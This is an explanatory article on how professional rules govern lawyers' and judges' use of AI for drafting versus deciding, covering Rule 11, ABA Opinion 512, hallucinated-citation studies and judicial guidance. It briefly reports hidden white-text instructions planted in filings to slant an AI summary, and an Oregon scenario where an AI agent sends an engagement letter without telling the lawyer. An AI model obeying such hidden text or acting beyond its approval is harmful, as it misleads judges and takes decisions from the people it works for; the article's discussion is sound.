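# Drafting and Deciding with AI: Where Professional Rules Draw the Line

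## How lawyers and judges answer for work that others draft

Lawyers and judges sign many documents they did not write. A junior lawyer drafts a brief, the written argument a party gives to a court, and a senior lawyer signs it. A judge's assistant drafts a ruling, and the judge issues it. The law has long accepted this, provided the signer answers for the result.

Large language models, programs that generate text after training on large amounts of it, now do some of this drafting. *AI and the Courts* (Lebovits, 2026) cites a December 2025 survey in which more than 60% of the 112 federal judges who responded reported using at least one AI tool in their judicial work, most often for legal research. Rules for both professions commonly let AI help write a document but forbid it to make the decision the document records. These rules depend on separating writing from deciding, and people who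 know the courts well disagree about how far the two can be separated.

### Who writes and who signs

Rule 11 of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, which govern civil cases in the federal trial courts, gives a signature on a filing its force. The rule's text, as hosted by Justia, requires at least one lawyer to sign every written motion or other paper, or the party personally if the party has no lawyer. Anyone who signs the paper, files it or later argues from it certifies that it meets certain standards "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02*, a state rule in much the same words, requires the person to certify that the paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay, and that its legal contentions rest on existing law or on a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law.

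An older version of the federal rule also treated the signature as a certificate that the signer had read the paper. The drafters removed that language as unnecessary. They explained in their official note, which Crushendo's *Rule 11* reproduces for law students, that the remaining duties "obviously require" someone to read a paper before filing it. None of these provisions depends on who wrote the text. *Reasonable Inquiry* (1985) traces the old idea behind them to Supreme Court Justice Joseph Story, who held that a lawyer's signature vouched for the substance of a pleading as well as its form, a reading that went beyond the historical sources he cited.

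Federal judges employ legal assistants, called law clerks, who research cases. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook*, no statute defines a clerk's duties, so the judge sets them. These usually include drafting orders and opinions (an opinion gives the reasons for a ruling) and checking the citations in them. Many judges also discuss pending cases with their clerks. Before a hearing, a clerk may write a bench memo, a short summary of both sides' briefs for the judge to use during argument. Some judges want the memo to recommend a result. Others do not want the clerk's views at all, or discourage anything that sounds like a conclusion until the lawyers have argued the case and the clerk has researched it thoroughly.

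The judge and clerk pass the opinion back and forth. Under the handbook, the clerk discusses the structure, rationale and result with the judge before planning the draft. Georgetown Law's *In Chambers Effective Writing Tips for the Judicial Interns and Law Clerks* (2025) gives the example of a clerk who starts with an outline and continues after the judge has reviewed and commented on it.

Sometimes a party writes the first draft of a ruling, called a proposed order, for the judge to sign. Typically the judge has already ruled aloud in court and asks the winning side to write up the ruling, which is close to taking dictation. A clerk then checks that the losing side agrees the text matches the ruling. But some judges also ask the lawyers for proposed findings of fact and conclusions of law, a full account of what the evidence proved and which legal principles apply, and revise these before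 adopting any of them. The judge may receive such a draft before deciding the case, and how much of the deciding the judge then does depends on how hard the judge works on the draft.

### Rules, advice, orders and penalties

Lawyers answer to several authorities, which do not all bind them in the same way. Conduct rules are the broadest. The American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organization, publishes a template called the Model Rules, which binds lawyers only where a state has adopted it. *Robots, Rules, and Responsibility* (Smith-Butler, 2025) sorts the ethical questions about AI under existing rules, including Rule 1.1 on competence, Rule 1.6 on confidentiality, and Rules 5.1 and 5.3 on supervising others' work. A lawyer who breaks a state's version of these rules faces professional discipline. Judges have separate conduct rules, and often a separate body to enforce them.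 Lebovits explains that in New York, grievance committees oversee lawyers, while a Commission on Judicial Conduct oversees judges.

Advisory ethics opinions interpret the conduct rules. The first of the Minnesota Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board's *Opinions* describes such opinions as guidance for lawyers that does not bind the state's supreme court. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, is advice of this kind on generative AI. Humiston (2024), in *Ethics guidance for generative AI use*, recommended it to any lawyer with even a minor interest in the subject.

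The judge hearing a lawsuit enforces Rule 11 in that case through sanctions, which are penalties a court imposes on a lawyer or a party. Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11* explains that a sanction should go no further than needed to deter a repetition, that it can fall on the lawyer, the firm or the client, and that an opponent who wants one must first give the other side 21 days to withdraw the paper. Lebovits mentions powers that courts have outside Rule 11, including fines, referrals to disciplinary bodies and orders striking papers from the case. The best-known AI example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York federal court sanctioned lawyers in 2023 for citing invented cases. Courts can also penalize litigants without lawyers, as a New York appeals court did in May 2026 when it ordered one to pay $250 for citing a single nonexistent case.

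A standing order is an instruction from a judge or court that applies to every case before it. New York's trial judges call theirs Part rules. Justice Aaron Maslow in Brooklyn requires every motion to disclose whether its author used generative AI and, if so, which tool and in which passages. He also requires a certification, a signed statement that someone has reviewed the AI-generated material for accuracy. Lebovits has not adopted such a rule, reasoning that a lawyer's signature already certifies this.

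### How a citation comes to be invented

An American case citation has a fixed form: the parties' names, then a volume number, the abbreviated title of a series of law reports and a page number, as in 995 F.2d 348. A language model learns that form easily because it appears millions of times in the training text, but nothing in a case's name predicts its volume or page. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays to show how a lack of pattern leads to errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could in principle teach the model to say when it doesn't know. But most tests that developers use to judge models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always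 guesses scores higher than one that abstains. A model asked for a supporting case therefore tends to supply one, with a plausible name and a correctly formatted citation. Unless the software adds a search step, the model does this without looking the case up.

Lawyers use the term "hallucinated citation" for a language model's reference to a case, quotation or statute that does not exist or does not say what the writer claims. The evidence fits the explanation about rare facts fairly well. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations? (2026)* tested three freely accessible models on two data-protection laws in English and Arabic. In both languages, the models cited the much-discussed European regulation almost perfectly but fabricated most of their citations to the Saudi law, and they stated 91% of the fabrications with high confidence. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models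 on producing American case authorities without a source to consult. For 20 of them, more than 94% of answers on the hardest recall tasks were misleading, meaning that the model named a specific authority that was wrong or matched poorly.

Newer models have not simply outgrown the problem. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model and checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. Early models invented about 25% of them. The best model from mid-2024 got that down to 1.23%, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, was back up at 6.57%. These figures are a floor, since Liu and colleagues counted only cases that did not exist or whose name did not match the reference. They would have counted "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", for example, because the case on that page is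 *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

A false citation can also be much harder to spot. Liu and colleagues sort the ones they found in real court filings into five types: nonexistent cases, mismatched names, wrong page references, altered quotations and real cases that do not support the point. In one Pennsylvania filing, a lawyer cited a real defamation decision for a requirement that the decision never discusses. This last type may well be the larger problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models produced 5,140 citations to numbered legal provisions; 1.6% of the provisions did not exist, while 45.2% were real but did not support the claim. The models varied widely, and the best was right about 90% of the time. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that a public tracker now lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 933 of which involve a real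 authority cited for something it does not support.

Demir also tested the guessing separately. Each model read a passage from a court opinion that cited an earlier case, then chose from a list the holding (the point of law a case decided) for which the court had cited it. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". The six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. All six were inexpensive, and those with a reasoning setting ran at the lowest level above none, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

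Every mistake described so far is an error of commission, a mistake present in the text. A reader can catch it through verification, which means checking the output against an independent source such as the reported case or the trial record. People still do most of this checking by hand, as Liu and colleagues point out, and it can take a lot of time, especially when the cited case does not exist. An error of omission, such as leaving out the controlling case, isn't visible in the text, so a reader could verify every citation in a brief without noticing it.

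### Which steps are wording and which are judgment

A drafter may be asked for expression or judgment. Expression is the wording, order and format of a document whose content someone has already settled. Judgment is choosing among defensible answers, such as which claim to bring, which authority matters or who wins, and taking responsibility for the choice. A lawyer who tells a program to shorten a paragraph wants help with expression, while one who asks it which of three claims to bring is asking for judgment.

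Most steps in writing a brief or a ruling fall on one side of the line or the other. In the table, "record" means the evidence and filings in the case.

| Document | Step | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Choose the claim | Judgment |
| Brief | Find and read authorities, and decide which matter | Judgment |
| Brief | Summarize the record | Disputed |
| Brief | Select the arguments | Judgment |
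| Brief | Put the selected arguments in order | Wording |
| Brief | Concede points | Judgment |
| Brief | Choose what the draft leaves out | Disputed |
| Brief | Write the sentences | Wording |
| Brief | Sign | Judgment |
| Ruling | Read the record | Judgment |
| Ruling | Summarize the record | Disputed |
| Ruling | Reach a result | Judgment |
| Ruling | Choose the reasons for it | Judgment |
| Ruling | Choose what the opinion leaves out | Disputed |
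| Ruling | Write the reasons out | Wording |
| Ruling | Sign | Judgment |

Putting arguments in order counts as wording only if the lawyer already knows which argument is strongest. A lawyer who lets the program work that out has handed over some judgment too. Signing takes only a second, but it counts as judgment because it is how a person takes responsibility.

The disputed steps are harder. Summarizing often requires a view of the case, although it looks clerical and courts give it to junior staff every day. Picking out the relevant facts can be close to mechanical if the judge has already settled the legal question, but often that question is still open. Suppose a buyer sues over a defective machine, and a ten-page summary of the evidence leaves out an email showing that the buyer knew about the defect. Whether the email matters depends on whether the buyer's knowledge matters in law.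 That may be the very question the judge has to decide, and a judge who reads only the summary will not face it.

The Federal Judicial Center's advice to clerks includes many precautions against summaries that could tilt a result. Clerks should expect the facts in motion papers to be incomplete, or at least slanted in the party's favor, and should compare each side's version with the exhibits. In a full research memo they should include too much, since deleting extra material is easier than adding what an earlier draft left out. When they check a finished opinion, they should confirm that it states the facts supporting the losing party, then check it against the briefs to make sure it covers every issue. These precautions also show why condensing remains in dispute, because each lets the assistant do it and relies on someone going back to the source afterward.

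There are four views on how much of this work AI may do. The first is that a lawyer may delegate drafting to AI, as to a junior colleague, but is responsible for everything in the document they sign. The second is that a judge may use AI to help draft a ruling but not to decide it. As Lebovits puts it, "A judge may delegate drafting, but never judgment." The third is that drafting is part of deciding. Posner (2013) made a similar point after thirty years as a federal appeals judge, writing that opinion writing "obviously cannot be divorced from decision making". The fourth is that AI should be allowed to decide some disputes itself.

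## First view: a lawyer may delegate drafting but answers for all of it

The case for letting AI draft starts from the old practice of lawyers signing other people's work. A client hires a lawyer to get competent work and someone to hold accountable if the work is bad. The client gets both whether the first draft came from a junior colleague, a contractor in another country or a language model. Because the lawyer answers for every sentence, no one has to work out which ones a machine wrote, which is often impossible after a few rounds of editing.

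Supporters also like that this view can outlast any particular product. Morris (2026), commenting on California's proposed AI rules for lawyers, would rather apply the existing duties than write a separate AI rule around a technology that will soon change. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) likewise holds that AI creates no new ethical duties and that lawyers have to apply the old ones in a new setting.

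### From outsourced work to AI drafts

The modern version of the argument comes from a dispute about outsourcing. By 2008, American firms were sending legal work to contractors, some of them overseas, and lawyers wanted to know whether the rules permitted it. The American Bar Association's *ABA Formal Opinion 08-451* (2008) allowed this, provided the lawyer "remains ultimately responsible" for competent service to the client. The ABA's ethics committee reasoned that the competence rule "does not require that tasks be accomplished in any special way", so a lawyer may work alone or hand tasks to a team.

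The committee's examples of outsourced work ranged from photocopying to hiring foreign lawyers to "develop legal strategies and prepare motion papers". Developing strategy requires judgment, so the ABA did not separate drafting from deciding in 2008. A lawyer could outsource either but had to supervise both.

In return, the committee wanted lawyers to vet the people they hired. It suggested reference checks, interviews and, for sensitive work, perhaps a visit to the contractor's office. A lawyer hiring foreign lawyers should ask whether their home country trained lawyers properly and disciplined bad ones. If it didn't, the lawyer should examine their work more closely. A firm did not ordinarily have to tell a client about a temporary lawyer who worked under its close supervision, but it needed the client's informed consent before sharing confidential information with outsiders it could not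 supervise that way.

The ABA later added outsourcing to its official comments on the Model Rules. According to the ABA Journal's *Changes to Model Ethics Rules Clarify Lawyers' Obligations When Using Outsourcing*, the drafters called the changes "neither an endorsement nor a rejection" of the practice. Formal Opinion 512 applied the same reasoning to generative AI in July 2024. Muchman (2024), a member of the ABA ethics committee, points out that Opinion 512 refers lawyers to the 2008 opinion for advice on supervising outside vendors.

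States have mostly agreed. The Alaska Bar Association lists Texas, North Carolina, Missouri, Kentucky, Florida and the District of Columbia among the places that reached similar conclusions. Oregon's general opinion on AI followed the ABA's so closely that NWSidebar's *Oregon Issues Ethics Opinion on AI in Law Practice* (2025) described it as "not plowing any new ground".

The comparison with contractors is imperfect. A contract lawyer has a license to lose and can usually explain why a case is missing from a memo, while an AI tool has no law degree and no disciplinary board can suspend it. Most of the questions the 2008 committee told lawyers to ask about a contractor don't apply to software, or apply only to the company that sells it. That may be why the 2024 committee set a limit that the 2008 committee had not.

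### What Formal Opinion 512 requires

The line appears in the discussion of competence, under Rule 1.1. AI may produce a draft that a lawyer finishes or an analysis on which a lawyer bases advice, but the lawyer may not rely "solely" on AI for tasks that call for professional judgment. Lawyers don't have to become AI experts, but they need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. Muchman explains that using AI to review documents requires more checking than using it to come up with ideas. She calls uncritical reliance on AI output "almost certainly malpractice".

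Rule 1.4 requires a lawyer to consult the client about how the lawyer will pursue the client's goals, and to explain enough for the client to make informed decisions. The lawyer need not mention every use of AI, but must disclose it if the client asks or if it affects whether the fee is reasonable. Before entering a client's confidential information into a tool that learns from what its users type, the lawyer needs the client's informed consent, and a standard waiver in the engagement letter is not enough.

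The lawyer must also consult the client when AI output will influence a significant decision. Suppose a client is suing for $500,000 and an AI tool puts the chance of winning at 30%. A lawyer who relies on that estimate to recommend settling for $150,000 must tell the client about the estimate, because the client decides whether to settle. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is less demanding. It requires a lawyer to consider telling the client about AI, and disclosure "may be appropriate" where AI materially affects how the lawyer makes decisions.

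Rule 3.3, on candor, forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of law or fact to a court, or to leave one uncorrected. The lawyer must also disclose any binding authority they know of that is directly against the client and that the other side hasn't cited. Under Opinion 512, lawyers should therefore review AI output before filing it and correct misstatements, misleading arguments and any failure to include controlling authority. Because Rule 3.3 covers only what a lawyer knows, one who unwittingly files an invented case has probably broken the competence rule first, and the duty to correct arises once the lawyer learns the truth. The Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) addresses whether competence and diligence also require a lawyer to identify misstatements in an opponent's filing and alert the court.

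Supervision Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI and make reasonable efforts, including training, to see that people follow them. A partner who has never used a chatbot could therefore breach Rule 5.1 by letting associates use one without a policy or instruction. Junior lawyers are also responsible for their own conduct, and under California's guidance they may not use AI in a way that violates their duties, even on a supervisor's orders.

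All this is advice, but Colorado has gone further and amended its rules. The Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) reports that on January 8, 2026, the state became the first American jurisdiction to adopt AI-specific changes to its ethics rules. The court made modest changes, adding a paragraph to the introductory section and revising the comments to Rule 1.1 without changing the rules themselves. The new comment ends: "Reliance on technology does not diminish the lawyer's duty to exercise independent judgment".

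### What "solely" rules out

Suppose a lawyer asks an AI tool which of three claims to bring. The tool recommends breach of contract and gives a page of reasons. The lawyer reads the reasons, finds them convincing and drafts the complaint accordingly. Has the lawyer relied solely on AI?

On a narrow reading, a lawyer who read the tool's analysis and agreed with it did not rely "solely" on the tool, because the lawyer's own reading and agreement also went into the choice. Firms routinely treat associates' work this way. A partner who reads an associate's memo and approves its recommendation has, by most accounts, exercised judgment, even if the associate did nearly all of the thinking. But if agreement is enough, "solely" excludes only output that nobody read, and a lawyer could hand every decision in a case to the tool as long as they read and agreed with each page.

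A stricter reading would require the lawyer to reach an independent conclusion, which means at least knowing why the other two claims are worse. California's guidance tends to support this reading. Its definition of competence goes beyond catching fabricated citations and requires that the lawyer, "and not the technology", keep control over strategy. Colorado's phrase "independent judgment" also suggests the stricter reading.

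The stricter reading is hard to enforce because a lawyer who weighed all three claims will file the same complaint as one who skimmed the page and approved it. A disciplinary board could ask why the lawyer rejected the fraud claim, but the lawyer could prepare a good answer afterward, perhaps with the same tool. In practice, "solely" probably excludes little once a lawyer has read the draft.

Supporters of this view can accept that, because they rely on responsibility more than on proof of independent thought. If a contract claim was a poor choice, the lawyer answers for choosing it, whoever thought of it. But the lawyer will be held responsible only if the choice turns out badly enough for someone to notice, and a client who loses may never learn that another claim would have won the case.

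### AI agents that act before anyone reads

The word "solely" matters more when a tool can act before anyone reads its output. AI agents plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human prompting. The Alabama State Bar contrasts them with a tool that drafts a response to the other side's requests for evidence when a lawyer asks for one. Bloomberg Government's *ABA Highlights AI's Challenges for Legal Education and Liability* describes an ABA task force's finding that legal AI is moving from summarizing documents toward agents. State bars have issued the detailed ethics guidance on agents.

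The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) describes a lawyer who gives an AI agent the goal of signing up a new client. The system splits the job among several agents. One gathers information from the person, another drafts an engagement letter (which sets the terms on which a lawyer takes a case), and a third enters the details in the firm's records. Because sending the letter would advance the goal, one of the agents may send it without telling the lawyer. In Oregon, whether someone is a client depends on what that person reasonably believes, so the lawyer may owe duties to someone the lawyer never chose to represent.

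Writing that letter is drafting, but sending it amounts to choosing a client. With an ordinary chatbot, a person has to take the draft and send it, whereas an agent can write and send the letter itself.

State bars have responded by trying to restore human oversight. Oregon's opinion calls it "prudent" to make an agent's independent actions subject to a lawyer's approval. California's firmer guidance bars lawyers from letting AI independently file documents, communicate with a court or make representations on their behalf, and requires a lawyer to review and approve anything that goes to the court. Lawyers must provide more oversight when a system has more freedom.

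Oregon and California reach this result through different rules. Oregon applies Rule 5.3, but NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) explains that the lawyer there must supervise the company providing the service. Oregon does not treat the agent itself as an "assistant". In California, the competence rule requires lawyers to supervise the software.

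A lawyer's approval at the end may come too late for some choices. California's guidance warns that agents may decide the order of legal steps and which issues to put first, and so shape strategy that belongs to the lawyer. If an agent passes over a fraud theory on the first day and spends the week on a contract claim, the lawyer who reviews the finished complaint will see a competent contract claim and no sign of the omission.

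It is also unclear how much of this will become binding. In August 2025 the California Supreme Court asked the state bar to consider adding AI principles to its conduct rules and providing further guidance on agents, according to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence*. The bar covered agents in its guidance, but the Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* criticizes the first draft of the rules for never using the term. On June 12, 2026 the bar's ethics committee approved the amendments for another 45 days of public comment.

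### Checking 40 contracts out of 400

Opinion 512 does not require a lawyer to review everything before it leaves the office. In its best-known example, a lawyer uses AI to summarize a large number of long contracts. If the lawyer first tests the tool on a smaller set, compares its summaries with those contracts and finds the summaries accurate, the lawyer need not read every contract. The committee does not say how large the smaller set should be.

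In a hypothetical case, a company is buying a business that has 400 contracts, and the AI summarizes each one. The buyer's lawyer picks 40 at random, reads them in full and finds no mistakes in their summaries. This test does not establish that the other 360 summaries are free of mistakes.

A statistical shortcut called the rule of three shows the limits of that conclusion. If the tool gets a fraction *p* of summaries wrong, the chance that all 40 in the sample are right is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/40, or 7.5%. At that rate, about 27 of the 360 unread summaries would be wrong, yet a random sample of 40 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty. The tool may well have made no mistakes, but the sample can't show that.

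Reading more contracts helps, but slowly. If the lawyer checked 100 and found no errors, they could be confident that no more than 10 of the 400 summaries were wrong, rather than 27. To be equally confident that no more than three were wrong, they would have to read 211 contracts, more than half, without finding an error.

These figures also assume that the lawyer notices every mistake. If the lawyer catches only four in five, a clean sample of 40 is consistent with an error rate of about 9%, or more than 30 bad summaries. The sample also has to be random, because a lawyer who checks 40 short contracts from the top of the pile, or runs a test on last year's deal, learns much less about the long and badly scanned contracts at the bottom.

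Whether 27 errors would matter depends on what they are. A wrong renewal date on an office-cleaning contract costs little. But if a summary leaves out a clause that lets the largest customer cancel when the business changes hands, the omission could cost more than the whole review saved. A lawyer might reasonably read every major customer contract and sample the rest, and the opinion's instruction to fit the checking to the task supports this.

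### Do lawyers have the evidence these rules assume?

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that for most legal work nobody has even a sample like the invented lawyer's. Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, read the rules, policies, bar reports and training materials that govern AI in the state's courts, including Part 161, which offers judges a model rule on AI in filings. These documents mostly give lawyers the same instructions: understand the tool, check its output in proportion to the task, then review the document and certify it.

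Williams argues that to follow these rules sensibly, a lawyer needs to know how often a given tool fails at a given task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Researchers have measured how often a few products fail, but not how serious the failures are or how easily people detect them. Williams cites Magesh and colleagues, who found wrong or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries on commercial legal research tools. Vendors have changed those products since, so the figures may be out of date. The New York State Bar Association acknowledges that independent studies and benchmarks are unavailable.

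According to Williams, institutions have filled the gap by prescribing training courses, written policies, small unpublished trials, and advice from specialists who have no better data than the lawyers consulting them. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a firm's written policy required independent verification, but one of its lawyers filed hallucinated citations anyway. One document Williams read tells legal aid groups to establish their own error rates, though they have little money for such work.

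For this view, the most important substitute is human review. Williams accepts that review can catch errors of commission, but argues that a lawyer can find an error of omission, such as a missing controlling decision, only by redoing the research. Williams writes, "Review of the output cannot discharge the duty, even in principle." If Williams is right, Opinion 512 has a problem, because it calls for lawyers who review AI output to correct a failure to include controlling authority.

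Williams overstates this somewhat. An experienced employment lawyer knows the leading cases and will often notice when one is missing. The opposing lawyer also has a strong incentive to find it, though by then the judge has the brief. And since 2024 the New York City Bar has told lawyers to supplement AI research with their own. But all three ways of catching the omission rely on knowledge from outside the draft. A lawyer working in an unfamiliar field may be the most tempted to use AI but has little of that knowledge.

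Williams does find good evidence for using software in one kind of legal work. In large lawsuits, software helps lawyers find the relevant documents among millions, and courts have accepted this for more than a decade. The documents form a fixed set, people can label a sample correctly at reasonable cost, and the law requires only an acceptable success rate.

The ABA's contract example is closer to this than to brief writing. The 400 contracts are a fixed set, and a lawyer can compare any summary with its contract to find omissions as well as misstatements, since everything the summary should mention is in the contract. A brief has no single source to compare it with, because what it should mention could be anywhere in the law or the trial record. The committee illustrated lighter checking with one of the few tasks where a sample can justify it, so the example gives little support for checking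 a brief the same way.

Defenders of the opinion still have a good answer to much of this. The committee tied the amount of checking to the tool and the task, and allowed less only where experience gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". A lawyer with no such basis has to check more. Even without a published error rate, that lawyer can take any of the options Williams concedes: turn down the work, do it without AI, use AI only for the parts that can be checked, check everything even if that means redoing it, or check what is practical and accept the risk on the rest.

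Lawyers have never had error rates for their junior colleagues, either. A partner judges a new associate from a few memos and a general impression, and still answers for the associate's brief. Responsibility in this sense doesn't depend on measurement. Williams similarly observes that a lawyer who certifies a filing takes personal responsibility for it without asserting that it was right to trust the tool.

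This view is clearer about who is responsible than about how much checking is enough. Over the years, a partner learns that one associate is careless with dates and another misses procedural points. An AI tool's weaknesses are harder to learn, because a company can change the model without changing its name, and a lawyer who has used it successfully on short documents may not realize that it does worse on long ones. Holding the lawyer responsible also doesn't always protect the client, who may have lost by the time the lawyer pays a fine or a malpractice claim for a missing case.

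The remaining safeguard is to check thoroughly whenever evidence is limited, which takes time. Williams describes a "verification-value paradox", in which checking uses up most of the time that AI saved. A lawyer who reads 100 of 400 contracts still saves a lot of time. But to check a brief, the lawyer has to do enough research to know what the draft should have contained, which is much of the work of writing it.

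## Second view: AI may help draft a ruling but must not decide it

The conduct rules let a lawyer outsource even strategy, as long as the lawyer supervises the work and answers for it. Judges have less freedom, because the public gives the power to decide cases to particular people, by election or appointment, and they can't delegate it to an assistant. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025), guidelines by five American judges and a computer science professor, starts from the principle that "judicial authority is vested solely in judicial officers, not in AI systems".

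Supporters of this view also argue that litigants expect the judge assigned to their case to weigh it, and that the court owes them this. A client who dislikes a lawyer's choices can hire someone else, but a litigant usually has to take the judge the court assigns. In *AI in Chambers*, Schlegel (2025), a Louisiana appeals judge who helped write the 2025 guidelines, says that interpreting the law, exercising discretion and assessing credibility call for human judgment. In the ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*, he adds that a court can sanction a lawyer who makes a mistake, whereas a judge's mistake "becomes the law".

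A judge who asks a chatbot which side should win is also taking advice that neither side has heard. New York's conduct rules let a judge consult an outside legal expert, but the judge must tell the parties who the expert is, give them a copy of any written advice and let them respond. Judges may consult their own staff more freely. As Lebovits points out, an AI tool is neither a person nor a member of staff, so neither rule naturally covers it. The problem is smaller if the tool only writes up a result the judge has already reached, since its output is then less likely to affect who wins.

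Supporters of this view treat wording a ruling differently from deciding it because judges already delegate the wording to clerks and interns, who also make mistakes. If a clerk may turn a judge's reasons into paragraphs, supporters see no objection in principle to a program doing so, and many courts need the help. In *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026), Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, says that filings keep increasing and that courts have to find an ethical way to keep up. Some judges have no team of clerks.

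### What the guidance allows

New York draws this line most clearly. Its court system's Interim Policy, adopted in October 2025, covers all judges and staff and treats AI as an assistive tool, never a substitute for human judgment or decision-making. Appendix 9 of the Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) applies that policy to judicial ethics. Judges may use approved tools for "assistance with drafting or editing" opinions, but they must not delegate decision-making or let AI-generated content replace their reasoning. They also may not use generative AI to investigate the facts or add to the evidence.

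Lebovits's summary, that a judge may delegate drafting but never judgment, is slightly more permissive than Appendix 9. The committee wrote of assistance with drafting, and added that AI must not "obscure or usurp" the judge's authorship. It did not explain what authorship means when a program has written most of the sentences. A judge who supplied every reason and edited every paragraph would presumably count as the author, but it is less clear whether a judge who supplied one line and approved the rest would.

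According to the committee, the Interim Policy also warns that general-purpose AI programs are unsuitable for legal writing and research. Yet the main tool open to New York judges is Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, a general-purpose program that the court system chose largely because it protects confidential information. Lebovits reports that the system was still reviewing the AI versions of the main legal databases in August 2026. The permission to draft with AI is therefore narrower in practice than it appears in Appendix 9.

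Dixon and colleagues are more cautious about opinions. Their list of possible uses includes drafting routine administrative orders, summarizing filings, building timelines and checking whether a party has misstated the law. For opinions, they mention only editing, proofreading and checking spelling and grammar in a draft. They did not mean the list to be exhaustive, so it doesn't rule out a first draft by AI, though it doesn't expressly approve one.

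In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) comes close to banning judges from letting AI decide a case, though it contains no outright ban. It says that judges "must always read the underlying documents" and that AI cannot replace their direct engagement with the evidence. Judges may use AI to summarize long texts if they take care that the summary is accurate. The guidance advises against using AI for legal analysis because public chatbots don't reason convincingly. It doesn't list writing a judgment as either a useful task or a discouraged one.

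The reading requirement also protects against a trick described in the English guidance. A party can hide instructions to a computer program in a document by using white text on a white background, which a person won't see. The hidden text might tell the program to play down the other side's evidence. A judge who reads the document itself, instead of relying on the program's summary, avoids the risk of unknowingly absorbing that slant.

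The advice against AI analysis may not last, since it depends on how good chatbots were in October 2025. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reports that judges across the courts and tribunals service now have Microsoft Copilot and that senior judges have publicly endorsed AI in judicial work. The duty to read the documents would remain even if the models improved, because it doesn't depend on their quality.

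In a letter to the Senate, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described the interim guidance on AI that federal judges received on July 31, 2025. The guidance cautions against delegating "core judicial functions" to AI, including decision-making, and recommends extreme caution when a case raises a new legal question. It also says judges should consider whether to disclose their use of AI. These are suggestions, not requirements. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* reports that the courts declined to share the document itself.

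Annex III of the European Union's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its maker intends it to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. High-risk systems are subject to requirements for documentation, testing and human oversight, which fall mainly on the companies that build them. Under Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, AI may support a judge's decision-making, but a human must make the final decision.

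Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has finished, or only prepare for an assessment. A program that polishes a judge's finished ruling probably qualifies, but one that proposes how the law applies to the facts probably doesn't. A program that writes full reasons from a judge's one-line result is hard to classify because the judge has chosen the winner but not finished the reasoning. The high-risk requirements were originally due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

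### One judge's workflow, step by step

Unlike these documents, Schlegel's guide explains how a judge would keep drafting and deciding apart day to day. Schlegel wrote it for appeals judges, as a personal starting point with no official status, and divided the work into ten phases.

Suppose a man sues over an injury and the defendant argues that he sued too late. The trial judge lets the case continue, and the defendant asks the appeals court to step in. In the first phase, the appeals judge uses no generative AI. The judge reads the briefs and the record, identifies the mistakes the defendant says the trial judge made, does some legal research and works out a direction for the analysis. The judge also considers whether the case is suitable for AI.

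The judge first uses the tool in the second phase, to produce a neutral bench memo with no conclusions. Schlegel gives sample prompts for a timeline, a list of disputed facts and a summary of what each side claims its exhibits prove. In the third phase, the judge tests how well the tool has understood the case by asking for the strongest argument for the trial judge's ruling, the best argument against it, and facts that one party emphasizes and the other ignores. The fourth phase is for writing down what the tool got wrong, so that the judge's staff learn where it is unreliable.

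The judge asks for a draft of the ruling only in the fifth phase, "once a position is set". The sample prompt is an instruction to grant or deny the request "for the following reasons", followed by a blank for the judge to fill in. The judge then revises the draft and, in the sixth phase, adjusts its tone to match earlier rulings.

In the seventh phase, the tool checks the draft for doubtful citations and overstatements. In the eighth, the judge's staff run the citations through a trusted legal database, and a person confirms that the record supports every factual statement and that the ruling deals with every alleged mistake. This order fits New York's guidance, which bars judges and staff from relying on an AI tool to verify that a case exists. The last two phases happen between cases. Once a month the judge compares AI-assisted rulings with traditional ones, and the staff keep a library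 of prompts that worked.

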